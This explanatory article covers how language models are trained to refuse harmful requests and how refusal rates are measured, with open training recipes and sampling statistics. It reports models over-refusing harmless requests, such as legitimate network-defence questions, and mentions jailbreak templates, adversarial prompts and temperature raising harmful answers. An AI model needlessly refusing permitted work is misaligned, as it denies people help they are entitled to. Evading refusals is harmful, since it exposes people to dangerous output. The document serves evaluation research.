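# Refusal training: why language models decline some harmful requests and miss others

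## What is a refusal, and how is it counted?

A refusal is a response in which a language model declines to do what a user asked. Companies train chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons, and researchers test how often the assistants refuse them.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer ends. A refusal is one possible continuation, with a probability like any other. This process does not include checking the request against a list of forbidden ones.

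The probabilities come from training. During pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers to improve the predictions. Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller round of training on chosen examples, and most of a model's tendency to decline harmful requests comes from it.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities used to draw each token. Suppose that at temperature 1, a token that opens a refusal has a probability of 90% and a token that opens a helpful answer has 10%, so the odds are 9 to 1. The software raises these odds to the power of one divided by the temperature. At 0.5 they become 81 to 1, and about 99% of answers open with a refusal. At 2 they shrink to 3 to 1, or 75%. At zero the software always picks the most likely token. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), an early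 test of needless refusals, used a temperature of zero so that the answer would be the same every time.

### Four kinds of response

Suppose a restaurant owner asks a model to write ten fake customer reviews. Declining, with or without a reason, is a refusal. Declining to write all ten but offering one sample review "to show the style" is a partial answer. Writing all ten, ready to post, is harmful compliance. Now suppose a rival is posting fake reviews and the owner asks how to recognise them. If the model declines this harmless request too, perhaps because it contains the words "fake reviews", that is an over-refusal.

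Real answers often fall between these types. Röttger and colleagues count an answer that only offers alternatives as a full refusal, so if the owner gets a polite template for inviting real reviews, they would count that as a refusal. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give answers between full compliance and flat refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes three options that the model learns to choose from: a direct answer, a refusal that points to something constructive, and a "safe-completion" that gives general guidance without the operational detail. A clarifying question ("Who are these reviews for?") fits none of the four types, but according to *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026), evaluations often score it as a refusal.

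### From answers to rates

To count refusals, a researcher samples one or more answers to each prompt in a set, and a judge, which can be a person, a rule or a model, labels the answers. The refusal rate is the share of answers that the judge labels as refusals. It is called the over-refusal rate when the prompts are harmless. The non-refusal rate is the share of answers to harmful prompts that the judge does not label as refusals.

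Researchers who study ways around refusals usually report an attack success rate. They allow up to some number of answers per request and count the request as a success if the judge finds at least one of them harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is a little misleading, because the rate is a share of requests, not of attempts. If 50 requests get ten answers each, and five of those requests get one harmful answer each, the attack success rate is 10%, although only 1% of the 500 answers are harmful.

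The count then depends on the judge. The simplest kind is a keyword rule. *SLDR* (2026), a paper on protecting models against malicious fine-tuning, uses a typical one, which counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any of six phrases, including "sorry", "cannot" and "it's important to". A refusal classifier is a model trained on examples of refusals and non-refusals. Other researchers have a general language model judge the answers using written instructions. Harm judges instead check whether the answer contains harmful content.

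The table applies three judges to answers that the restaurant owner might get. The keyword column uses the *SLDR* list. The refusal column follows the definition in *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a set of 440 harmful requests in 44 categories. Under that definition, every answer is a refusal unless it gives substantial, direct help, and adding disclaimers to such help does not make it a refusal.

| Request | Answer | Keyword rule | Refusal judge | Harm judge |
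|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write ten fake reviews | "Sorry, I won't do that." | refusal | refusal | harmless |
| Write ten fake reviews | "It's important to be honest," then ten fake reviews | refusal | not a refusal | harmful |
| Write ten fake reviews | "I'd rather help you find real ones." | not a refusal | refusal | harmless |
| How do I spot fake reviews? | "It's important to check the dates," then sound advice | refusal | not a refusal | harmless |

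The harm judge gives sound advice and a flat refusal the same label, so it cannot replace a refusal judge. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) makes this point with a programmer who asks how to "kill" a Python process, meaning to stop a running program. A correct answer and a lecture about violence would both be labeled harmless, even though the lecture is a refusal.

### Why judges disagree

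Keyword rules mistake some substantive answers for refusals and miss some real refusals. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports a hand check of 67 answers that a filter had flagged as refusals. Of these, 63 were real refusals, and the other four were long, substantive answers with a typical refusal phrase in the middle. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), a phrase rule applied to 50 hand-labelled answers to harmful instructions never mistook a non-refusal for a refusal, but it caught only 36% of the refusals because models decline in many ways. Rules that check only the opening words can also miss refusals that come later. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) documents answers that begin by offering to help with creative writing and then, a clause later, decline to produce fake reviews.

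How much the choice of judge matters depends on the answers being judged. *SORRY-Bench* compares judges with human labels on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect. Keyword matching scored 37, the general model GPT-4o scored 79, and several models fine-tuned for the task scored between 81 and 84. Half of the answers were to requests altered by methods such as slang, translation or code, which tend to produce odd replies. The gap is narrower on the plainer prompts of XSTest, where *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that string matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of answers and a trained classifier on 96.3%. Language-model judges also have biases. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), one person relabelled 100 answers, most of them chosen because they were awkward cases. In seven of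 the eight clear disagreements, the model judges labelled the answer a refusal and the person labelled it compliance.

Some disagreements come from differing definitions rather than errors. The written rulings in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) count a watered-down answer, which stays on the harmful topic but leaves out the specifics, as a refusal. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses a five-level scale from explicit refusal to full compliance and places an incomplete set of instructions at level three, which already counts as harmful. The scale also measures willingness, so instructions that would never work can still rank as harmful.

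Harm is generally harder to label than refusal. Rao and colleagues had three people label each of 1,725 answers, and their agreement was 0.72 for refusal and 0.50 for harm, where 1 is perfect agreement. Automatic judges show a similar pattern. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran two judge models over the answers of 21 open models. The judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.99, but their harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.36. For one Llama model, harmful compliance was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. Judge models are also better at spotting explicit material such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026).

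The worst figures come from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where judges did little better than chance against 6,642 human labels. The sample was deliberately hard. It included only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, many garbled by the methods used to obtain them. Judges seem to have particular trouble with incoherent answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions until it answered harmful requests with single letters, and a widely used harm judge marked many of those letters unsafe.

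Judge error does more damage to comparisons when it falls unevenly across models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both give harmful answers exactly half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. If the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on the first model and mostly misses on the second, the measured rates are 60% and 46%, and the second model looks safer even though the true rates are equal.

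### "Did not refuse" is not "helped"

A keyword rule looks for refusal phrases, but an answer without one may still not comply with the request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to three small models in languages with little text online. The attack success rate was 96.0% according to a keyword rule and 2.7% according to a language model that checked whether the answers were specific and convincing. Nobody had validated the language model's scores against human labels here, so 2.7% may be off too. But when the researchers read 50 selected answers from one model, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, which explains most of the gap for at least that model.

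Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a score around this distinction:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is rated 0 or 1, while specificity and convincingness are each rated from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing. On 1,361 answers also rated by humans on a scale from 0 to 1, string matching gave scores that were on average 0.48 higher than the human ratings, while this method's scores were 0.01 higher. A non-refusal rate is best read as an upper limit on how much useful harmful help a model gives, and it is often far above the actual amount.

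### One hundred harmful prompts, one hundred harmless ones

Set judge error aside for a moment and imagine four models that each answer 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts once.

| Model | Refusals on harmful prompts | Refusals on harmless prompts | Non-refusal rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 0% | 100% |
| Answers everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
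| Cautious | 95 | 30 | 5% | 30% |
| Selective | 90 | 5 | 10% | 5% |

If models are compared only by their non-refusal rate, the model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, even though it is, in the words of Röttger and colleagues, "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". The cautious model, with 35 mistakes in 200, also beats the selective model, with 15.

Gupta and Tanwisuth borrow a tool from psychology, signal detection theory, to separate a readiness to refuse from an ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They measure the ability as

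d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the refusal rate on harmful prompts, F is the refusal rate on harmless ones, and z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The cautious model gets 1.64 + 0.52, or about 2.2. The selective model gets 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9. A model that refuses both kinds of prompt equally often gets zero.

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. Every model was more inclined to refuse when the instructions stressed refusing than when they stressed answering. The effect on d′ was much smaller and varied by model. So a rise in the refusal rate may mean only that a model refuses more requests of every kind.

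A model's rate of refusing harmless prompts doesn't predict its rate of complying harmfully with toxic ones. Across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas audited, the two rates were practically uncorrelated (−0.03). On one benchmark, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied harmfully with 11.7% of toxic ones, while a Qwen model of similar size kept both rates below 1%.

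Even the pair of rates doesn't show how a model's failures are distributed across topics. The selective model answered ten of the 100 harmful prompts. If those prompts cover ten topics equally, the model might have answered one prompt on each topic, or it might have refused everything on nine topics and answered everything on the tenth. Its refusal rate is 90% either way, but in the second case anyone interested in the tenth topic faces no refusals.

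Refusal rates can be uneven across topics. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from students defending computer networks in a competition. The three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of requests overall, but 43.8% of those about hardening systems against attack and none of those about reading logs. For harmful requests, Al Hasan and Biswas found that Airavata complied with 4.2% of the toxic prompts in a hate-speech benchmark, but 9.0% of those about people with mental disabilities. They suspect that the model had little training data for that group, but they could not check.

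A high average refusal rate gives little information about where a model fails. A natural first guess is that models refuse more reliably on the kinds of requests for which developers supplied more training examples. The central question about refusal training is how far that guess holds, and what else makes a model decline one harmful request and answer another.

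## How are models trained to refuse?

Developers teach a model to refuse after pretraining, first by training it to imitate example answers and then by training it on comparisons between pairs of answers. A base model, which has had only pretraining, is likely to continue a request for fake reviews by writing them. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety training, compares models from several families before and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. The base models refused almost nothing, while the tuned models reliably refused harmful prompts but also refused more harmless ones.

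### Answers to imitate

In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with helpful answers. Training makes these answers more probable by reducing the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired answer. A refusal with a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3, and at 90% the loss is 0.1. Training raises the probability of each token in the refusal, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

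Over the whole dataset, the loss is a weighted sum:

loss = α × (loss on harmful prompts paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless prompts paired with helpful answers)

The weight α ranges from 0 to 1. At 1, the model trains only on refusals, and nothing in the loss penalizes it for refusing a harmless request, such as one for a soup recipe. At 0, it trains on no refusals. In between, a higher α makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests, but also more likely to refuse harmless ones.

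Developers usually set α through the mix of data rather than as an explicit number, and their mixes vary widely. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) tested mixes with between 5% and 30% refusals, plus one with only refusals to see the model collapse into refusing. The study's surviving records do not give the number of examples for each ratio, so the results cannot separate the effect of the ratio from that of the amount of training. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) uses 5,000 safety prompts and 5,000 general ones by default.

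Refusals' share of the examples can also differ from their weight in the loss. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a fully documented recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, weights every token equally in the loss. Suppose that 12 of every 100 examples are refusals of 50 tokens each, and the other 88 are answers of 400 tokens each. Refusals then make up 12% of the examples but less than 2% of the tokens, so α is below 0.02.

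Other language models now write many of the refusals used in training. *Safety Mid-Training* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the answers for one version of its data. Claude was told whether each prompt came from the safety group or the general group, and was instructed to refuse every prompt in the safety group and suggest a legitimate alternative. Whether the model in training saw a refusal therefore depended on which group the prompt came from.

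### Pairs to compare

In preference training, each prompt comes with two answers, one chosen and one rejected. If a restaurant owner asks for ten fake reviews, the chosen answer might refuse and offer to help invite real ones, while the rejected answer might provide the fake reviews.

The older way to use such pairs starts with a reward model, a language model that developers have altered to give a single number, r, to an answer. They train it to reduce

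loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result can be read as the probability that a judge would prefer the chosen answer. If the refusal gets a 2 and the fake reviews get 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability is 82%.

Next comes reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The assistant writes its own answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm maximises

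r(answer) − β × (drift from the starting model)

Without the second term, the assistant could learn to produce strange text that happens to score well. A larger β keeps the assistant closer to how it behaved before this training.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant on the pairs themselves. Its loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))])

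where p is a probability under the model in training and p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage. Suppose β is 1 and training moves the two answers as follows. (Real probabilities of whole answers are far smaller, but only the ratios matter.)

| Answer | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (chosen) | 2% | 4% | 2 |
| Ten fake reviews (rejected) | 4% | 1% | 1/4 |

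Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Training makes the refusal more likely and the fake reviews less likely. Afterwards, the refusal's ratio is eight times that of the fake reviews, and the loss is 0.12.

The loss would be just as low if the refusal had fallen to 1% and the fake reviews to 0.25%, because DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between them. The lost probability would go to answers outside the pair, which could include a different set of fake reviews, so a low loss doesn't prove that a model refuses. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports an extreme case with a small Brazilian Portuguese model. After one DPO run, the model ranked nearly all its training pairs correctly but refused none of 16 harmful prompts held back for testing. The paper attributes this to the small dataset and the model's strong prior tendency to comply.

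For harmless prompts, developers can reverse the pair, so that the chosen answer is helpful and the rejected one is a refusal. One version of the data for *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* is built this way. *How I Aligned Your Model* describes the same arrangement, with the model's own needless refusal as the rejected answer where one is available.

### Who decides which answer is better?

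People can pick the better of two answers, but it is cheaper to have a language model do it by following written instructions. Anthropic introduced one such method, constitutional AI, in 2022. A model reads a request, two answers and a principle, such as "the answer should not help anyone deceive the public". It picks the answer that fits the principle better, and its choices become the preference data.

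OpenAI researchers described rule-based rewards for safety training in 2024. A grader model checks an answer against a list of simple statements, and each statement that is true of the answer adds or subtracts points. For the fake reviews, a developer might give one point for declining and one for offering an honest alternative, subtract one for lecturing, and subtract three if the answer contains any usable fake review. A polite refusal with an offer of help would get 2, a refusal with a lecture would get 0, and the ten reviews would get −3. Reinforcement learning can use this total as the reward or add it to a reward model's score.

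A written rule can cover topics for which nobody has written an example answer, but during training the grader applies it only to the prompts that developers include. The choice of rules also matters. In the Tülu 3 recipe, Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o rate four answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random lower-rated answer became the rejected one. Harmlessness was not among the criteria, and a refusal does not follow the user's instruction, so the judge could plausibly mark it down.

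### The safety data in two open recipes

The Allen Institute for AI built the Tülu 3 models on Meta's base models and published the data and scores for each stage. A year later, it published the same information in *Olmo 3* (2025) for models it had pretrained itself. The Olmo 3 models come in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out its reasoning first.

Both recipes use the same three safety datasets. CoCoNot contains requests that a model should not simply carry out. Some are unsafe, while others are incomplete, impossible to answer, or treat the model as a human. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix contain both plain requests and adversarial ones, which are worded to get around refusals. The plain and adversarial requests each include harmful and harmless prompts. Han, Rao and colleagues introduced WildGuardMix with *WILDGUARD*, their 2024 work on judging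 refusals and harm.

The table shows how many prompts from each dataset were used for supervised fine-tuning. Olmo 3 Think is the version with 7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 Instruct | Olmo 3 Think 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 10,983 | 10,957 | 10,227 |
| WildJailbreak | 50,000 | 49,965 | 41,100 |
| WildGuardMix | 50,000 | 49,373 | 38,315 |
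| All safety prompts | 110,983 | 110,295 | 89,642 |
| All prompts | 939,344 | 2,152,112 | 2,268,468 |
| Safety share | 11.8% | 5.1% | 4.0% |

The number of safety prompts hardly changed from Tülu 3 to Olmo 3 Instruct, but their share of the mix fell by more than half because the rest of the data grew. There are fewer refusals than safety prompts because the harmless look-alikes come with helpful answers. Lambert and colleagues say they aimed to balance synthetic plain requests, synthetic adversarial requests, real conversations and prompts written by annotators, but their published counts are by dataset and do not show how many prompts of each type the model saw.

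Preference training reuses some of the same prompts. Safety prompts make up 15% of the pool that Lambert and colleagues list for that stage and 10% of the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct.

To see what the safety data contributed, Lambert and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model again without it. The average score on six safety benchmarks fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills stayed roughly the same. The benchmarks reward refusing harmful prompts, and two also reward answering harmless ones. The retrained model was still about level with Meta's assistant, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which scored 75.2. It may have learned to refuse from the remaining training data, which includes 100,000 real conversations with GPT-4, but the experiment does not test this.

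### How safety scores change by stage

Supervised fine-tuning gave the Tülu 3 models their highest safety scores, and preference training then lowered those scores. "B" in the table stands for billions of parameters.

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
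| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

The losses were mostly on adversarial prompts. The 8B Tülu 3 model's score on HarmBench, which consists largely of plain harmful requests, fell from 98.4 after the first training stage to 94.7 after the last. Its score fell further, from 88.3 to 62.0, on Do-Anything-Now, which puts such requests inside well-known jailbreak templates. Its score on XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless look-alikes, rose from 90.4 to 93.3.

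The Olmo 3 figures show more of what preference training did, because they separate harmful from harmless adversarial prompts on the WildJailbreak test:

| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 80.9% | 88.1% |
| After DPO | 72.5% | 96.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.1% | 98.0% |

The model answered more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts. It also got better at distinguishing them. Gupta and Tanwisuth measure this ability with d′, which works out at about 2.1, 2.4 and 2.6 for the three stages. The 32B model changed more sharply. After DPO it refused 51.5% of the harmful prompts, down from 83.5%, and answered 99.6% of the harmless ones, up from 86.9%.

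The source of the chosen answers may explain part of this. For many of the pairs, *Olmo 3* takes the chosen answer from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model in the same family, on the assumption that the larger model's answer is generally better. But in the same mode, without written reasoning, Qwen 3 32B refused only 25.7% of the harmful WildJailbreak test prompts. If it behaved similarly on the training prompts, many of the chosen answers to harmful adversarial requests were not refusals. Nobody has isolated this effect, and other pairs in the data came from a GPT judge.

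The Think models suggest that the number of safety prompts alone doesn't determine how well a model refuses. The 7B version learned from nearly 90,000 safety prompts, again taken from the Tülu 3 collection, yet scored 65.8 after supervised fine-tuning, against 89.5 for the Instruct version. One difference is that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 wrote the answers for the Think version, and a safety prompt can teach a model to refuse only if the answer paired with it is a refusal. The rest of the training data differed too, so the gap can't be attributed to those answers alone.

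The last stage, reinforcement learning, used data covering mathematics, coding, instruction-following and general chat, with no separate safety category. Yet when the developers extended this stage for Olmo 3 Think 32B from 750 steps to 2,300, the model's safety average rose from 68.8 to 83.6. It refused 71.7% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, up from 25.6%, and answered 92.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99.7%. A language model graded the quality of the chat answers, and it may have caused the change by rewarding refusals where they seemed appropriate.

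### Where the examples come from

People who build safety datasets generally start with a list of the types of requests to cover, so the data has the most examples of the types they thought of. CoCoNot follows a taxonomy of requests that a model should not carry out. HarmBench, a test set, sorts its prompts by seven types of harm, including cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. A type of request missing from such a list may still enter a dataset through real conversations, but nobody makes sure it does.

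Developers also choose which languages the safety data covers. The Tülu 3 mix includes 100,000 prompts from the multilingual dataset Aya, but these are separate from its safety data. Developers who want refusals in another language often translate an existing dataset. The 10,000 harmful pairs in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* came from a translation of BeaverTails into Modern Standard Arabic. A translation keeps the topics of the original and adds no requests that only an Arabic speaker would think to make. The project also had 12,077 prompts that people had written in Arabic, but it kept them for testing.

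The adversarial prompts in a dataset can only reflect attack methods that its makers know or can get a model to generate. Developers then reuse these datasets for years. WildJailbreak, from 2024, was used to train Tülu 3 that year and Olmo 3 in 2025. In October 2026 it still supplied a third of the default fine-tuning mix in *Safety Mid-Training*, including about two-thirds of the mix's safety prompts. Models from different developers can therefore inherit the same strengths and gaps.

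Safety tests can have the same gaps as the training data. Two of the six benchmarks in the Tülu 3 safety average come from the same projects as the training data. Lambert and colleagues removed training prompts that overlapped with the tests (0.7% of WildJailbreak and 1.1% of WildGuardMix), but the remaining prompts still resemble the test prompts in origin and style. The 8B model's final score of 98.5 on the WildGuard test therefore measures refusal where training examples were plentiful. The team kept some benchmarks for other skills unseen until the end, but none for safety. *Olmo 3* adds four safety tests, including StrongREJECT, where the 7B Instruct model's score fell from 93.5 after supervised fine-tuning to 88.1 at the end of training.

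Outsiders know much less about the assistants that most people use. Lambert and colleagues found that, as of November 2024, none of the top 50 chat models in a popular public ranking had released its post-training data, the material used after pretraining. Companies have been more open about their methods. In 2025, for example, Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI described the kinds of answer that GPT-5 learns to choose from when a request is risky. But no leading company appears to have published a count of its safety prompts by topic, language and type of attack. Researchers can compare refusals directly with the training data in open models such as Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, but for ChatGPT or Claude they have to guess at the data from what the model refuses.

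## Does a model refuse the same request every time?

Repeating a request usually produces the same outcome, but not always. Because of the random draws, two people can ask for ten fake reviews in exactly the same words, and one may get them while the other is refused. For most harmful prompts, the probability of a refusal is close to 0 or 1, so the outcome rarely changes. For the rest, the probability is in between, and a test that takes one answer per prompt records whichever outcome happened to come up.

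### Twenty answers to each prompt

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how common the in-between cases are. The study used four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and 876 harmful prompts from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in sampling. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

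Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts got more than one label. A single odd answer out of 20 is enough for that, so Larsen also defines a stability index:

stability index = answers with the most common label / all answers

The index is 1 if all 20 labels match and can fall to about a third. One request for copyrighted material got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8.

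| Model | Answers that were refusals | Prompts whose label changed | Unstable prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 18.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 27.3% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 26.3% | 12.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 27.7% | 11.8% |

A model that refuses often can still be inconsistent. Qwen 3 refused the most but also had the largest share of prompts whose label changed.

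Models are less consistent at higher temperatures. Among five answers to the same prompt at a single temperature, the label changed for 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1, averaged over the models. Llama was the most sensitive, going from 5.1% to 23.6%. But the compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, which Larsen thinks may be because the answers were less coherent.

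A model's answers can vary even at temperature 0, where it makes no random draws. At that setting, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to only 17.6% of prompts. The variation probably comes from tiny rounding differences in the graphics chips, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

Some of the changes in label come from the judge. Of the 154 prompts to which Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers at temperature 0, nine still got mixed labels. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, also labelled the answers of two of the models. When Larsen kept only the answers on which both judges agreed, the share of prompts with a changed label fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Much of the rest is switching between refusals and partial answers. If partial answers are counted as refusals, the four-model average falls from 24.9% to 11.4%, so roughly one prompt in nine got full compliance at least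 once and a refusal or partial answer at least once.

The unstable prompts were concentrated in a few topics. The 112 copyright prompts had an average index of 0.57, and 89% of them were unstable. The 15 self-harm prompts averaged 0.99, and none was unstable. Larsen suggests that models respond inconsistently when it is unclear whether a request is harmful, and that safety training gives clearer guidance on self-harm. This is plausible, but the study did not examine any training data. Larsen also assigned the topics by keyword, and the counts are slightly inconsistent. The copyright, hacking and misinformation percentages imply 132 unstable prompts, but the highest total reported for any model is about 125. These problems are too small to explain the difference between copyright and self-harm, but I would not rely on the exact percentages.

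All four models are small, and none is very recent. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* tests newer models with up to 27 billion parameters, including Qwen 3.8 and Gemma 4. It takes the prompts that each of seven models refuses at temperature 0 and samples ten more answers to each. At temperature 1, between 3% and 17% of these prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal, depending on the model. At temperature 2, between 15% and 38% did. Some of the prompts were harmless, so not every non-refusal was a failure.

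### Small probabilities and many tries

If a model fails to refuse a prompt with probability p, the chance of at least one non-refusal in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails to refuse a prompt 2% of the time, the chance that it does so at least once in 20 tries is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The prompt would get 20 refusals out of 20 about two-thirds of the time, so a study the size of Larsen's would usually record it as perfectly stable.

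The same formula shows how much a test can prove when the model refuses every time. If the true non-refusal rate were 1%, the model would still refuse 300 times out of 300 in about 5% of such tests (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So at 95% confidence, 300 refusals out of 300 rule out only non-refusal rates above about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this limit is 3 divided by the number of tries.

Tests of leading models are often smaller than that. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 15 biology requests that any model ought to refuse, sending each request five times. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, refused all 75 times. The 95% interval for their refusal rate runs from 95.1% to 100%, which is consistent with a non-refusal rate of almost 5%. That interval is too narrow, because it treats five answers to the same request as independent. For the Claude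 models, the refusals came from a content filter in the company's service, so they are little evidence of what the models themselves would have written.

If a model fails to refuse one in 10,000 harmful requests and users send a million, it will fail to refuse 100 of them on average. A test with 300 answers would miss the problem 97% of the time, and ruling out a failure rate that high would take about 30,000 refusals in a row.

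### What an average hides

On a test of 1,000 harmful prompts, two very different models can both have a non-refusal rate of 1%. One fails to refuse each prompt 1% of the time, while the other always fails to refuse the same ten prompts and always refuses the rest.

| | Every prompt fails 1% of the time | Ten prompts always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures with one answer per prompt | 10 | 10 |
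| Prompts with at least one failure after 100 answers each | about 634 | 10 |
| Expected failures when the ten failed prompts are asked once more | 0.1 | 10 |

The two models can't be distinguished by asking each prompt once, but repeating the failed prompts quickly shows which is which. The models also need different tests. For the first, it takes about 300 answers to a prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, so checking all 1,000 prompts this way would take 300,000 answers. For the second, one answer per prompt is enough, but the test needs enough different prompts. If 1% of all possible requests always fail, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

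How many answers a tester should collect per prompt depends on what the tester wants to find out. In Larsen's data for Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the most common of the 20 labels 92.5% of the time, three answers 95.1% and ten answers 97.8%. Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt, which is reasonable for finding out what a model usually does, but three answers will almost never reveal a failure that happens once in 1,000 tries.

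Real models show both patterns. In the main part of *RefusalBench*, which uses 141 other biology prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each refused about a third of the harmless ones. If every harmless prompt had the same one-in-three chance of refusal, the two versions would have disagreed on about 100 of the roughly 234 harmless trials. They disagreed on only 6 of 703 trials across the whole set, so the needless refusals depended almost entirely on the prompt rather than on random sampling.

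Failures that are rare but spread over many prompts show up only with far more sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests 10,000 times. The table gives the share of requests with at least one answer that the judge called harmful.

| Model | One answer at temperature 0 | 10,000 answers at temperature 1 |
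|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 are level on the first measure but differ by ten points on the second. Judge error matters more here than in an ordinary test, because a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself put about 63% of the requests on the list. The low figure for Olmo 3 suggests that this judge's false alarms are rarer than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but they could be more common on other models' answers.

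### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Nobody can sample 10,000 answers to every request, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an old statistical method for rare events. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, then correct for the alteration by giving each harmful answer the weight

probability under the original model / probability under the altered copy

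Suppose the altered copy gives a certain harmful answer with probability 1 in 10 and the original with probability 1 in 100,000. Each time the copy gives that answer, it counts as one ten-thousandth of a harmful answer. The estimated rate for the original is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples. With 500 samples, the method can estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000, where ordinary sampling would probably find nothing. It requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it on ChatGPT or Claude.

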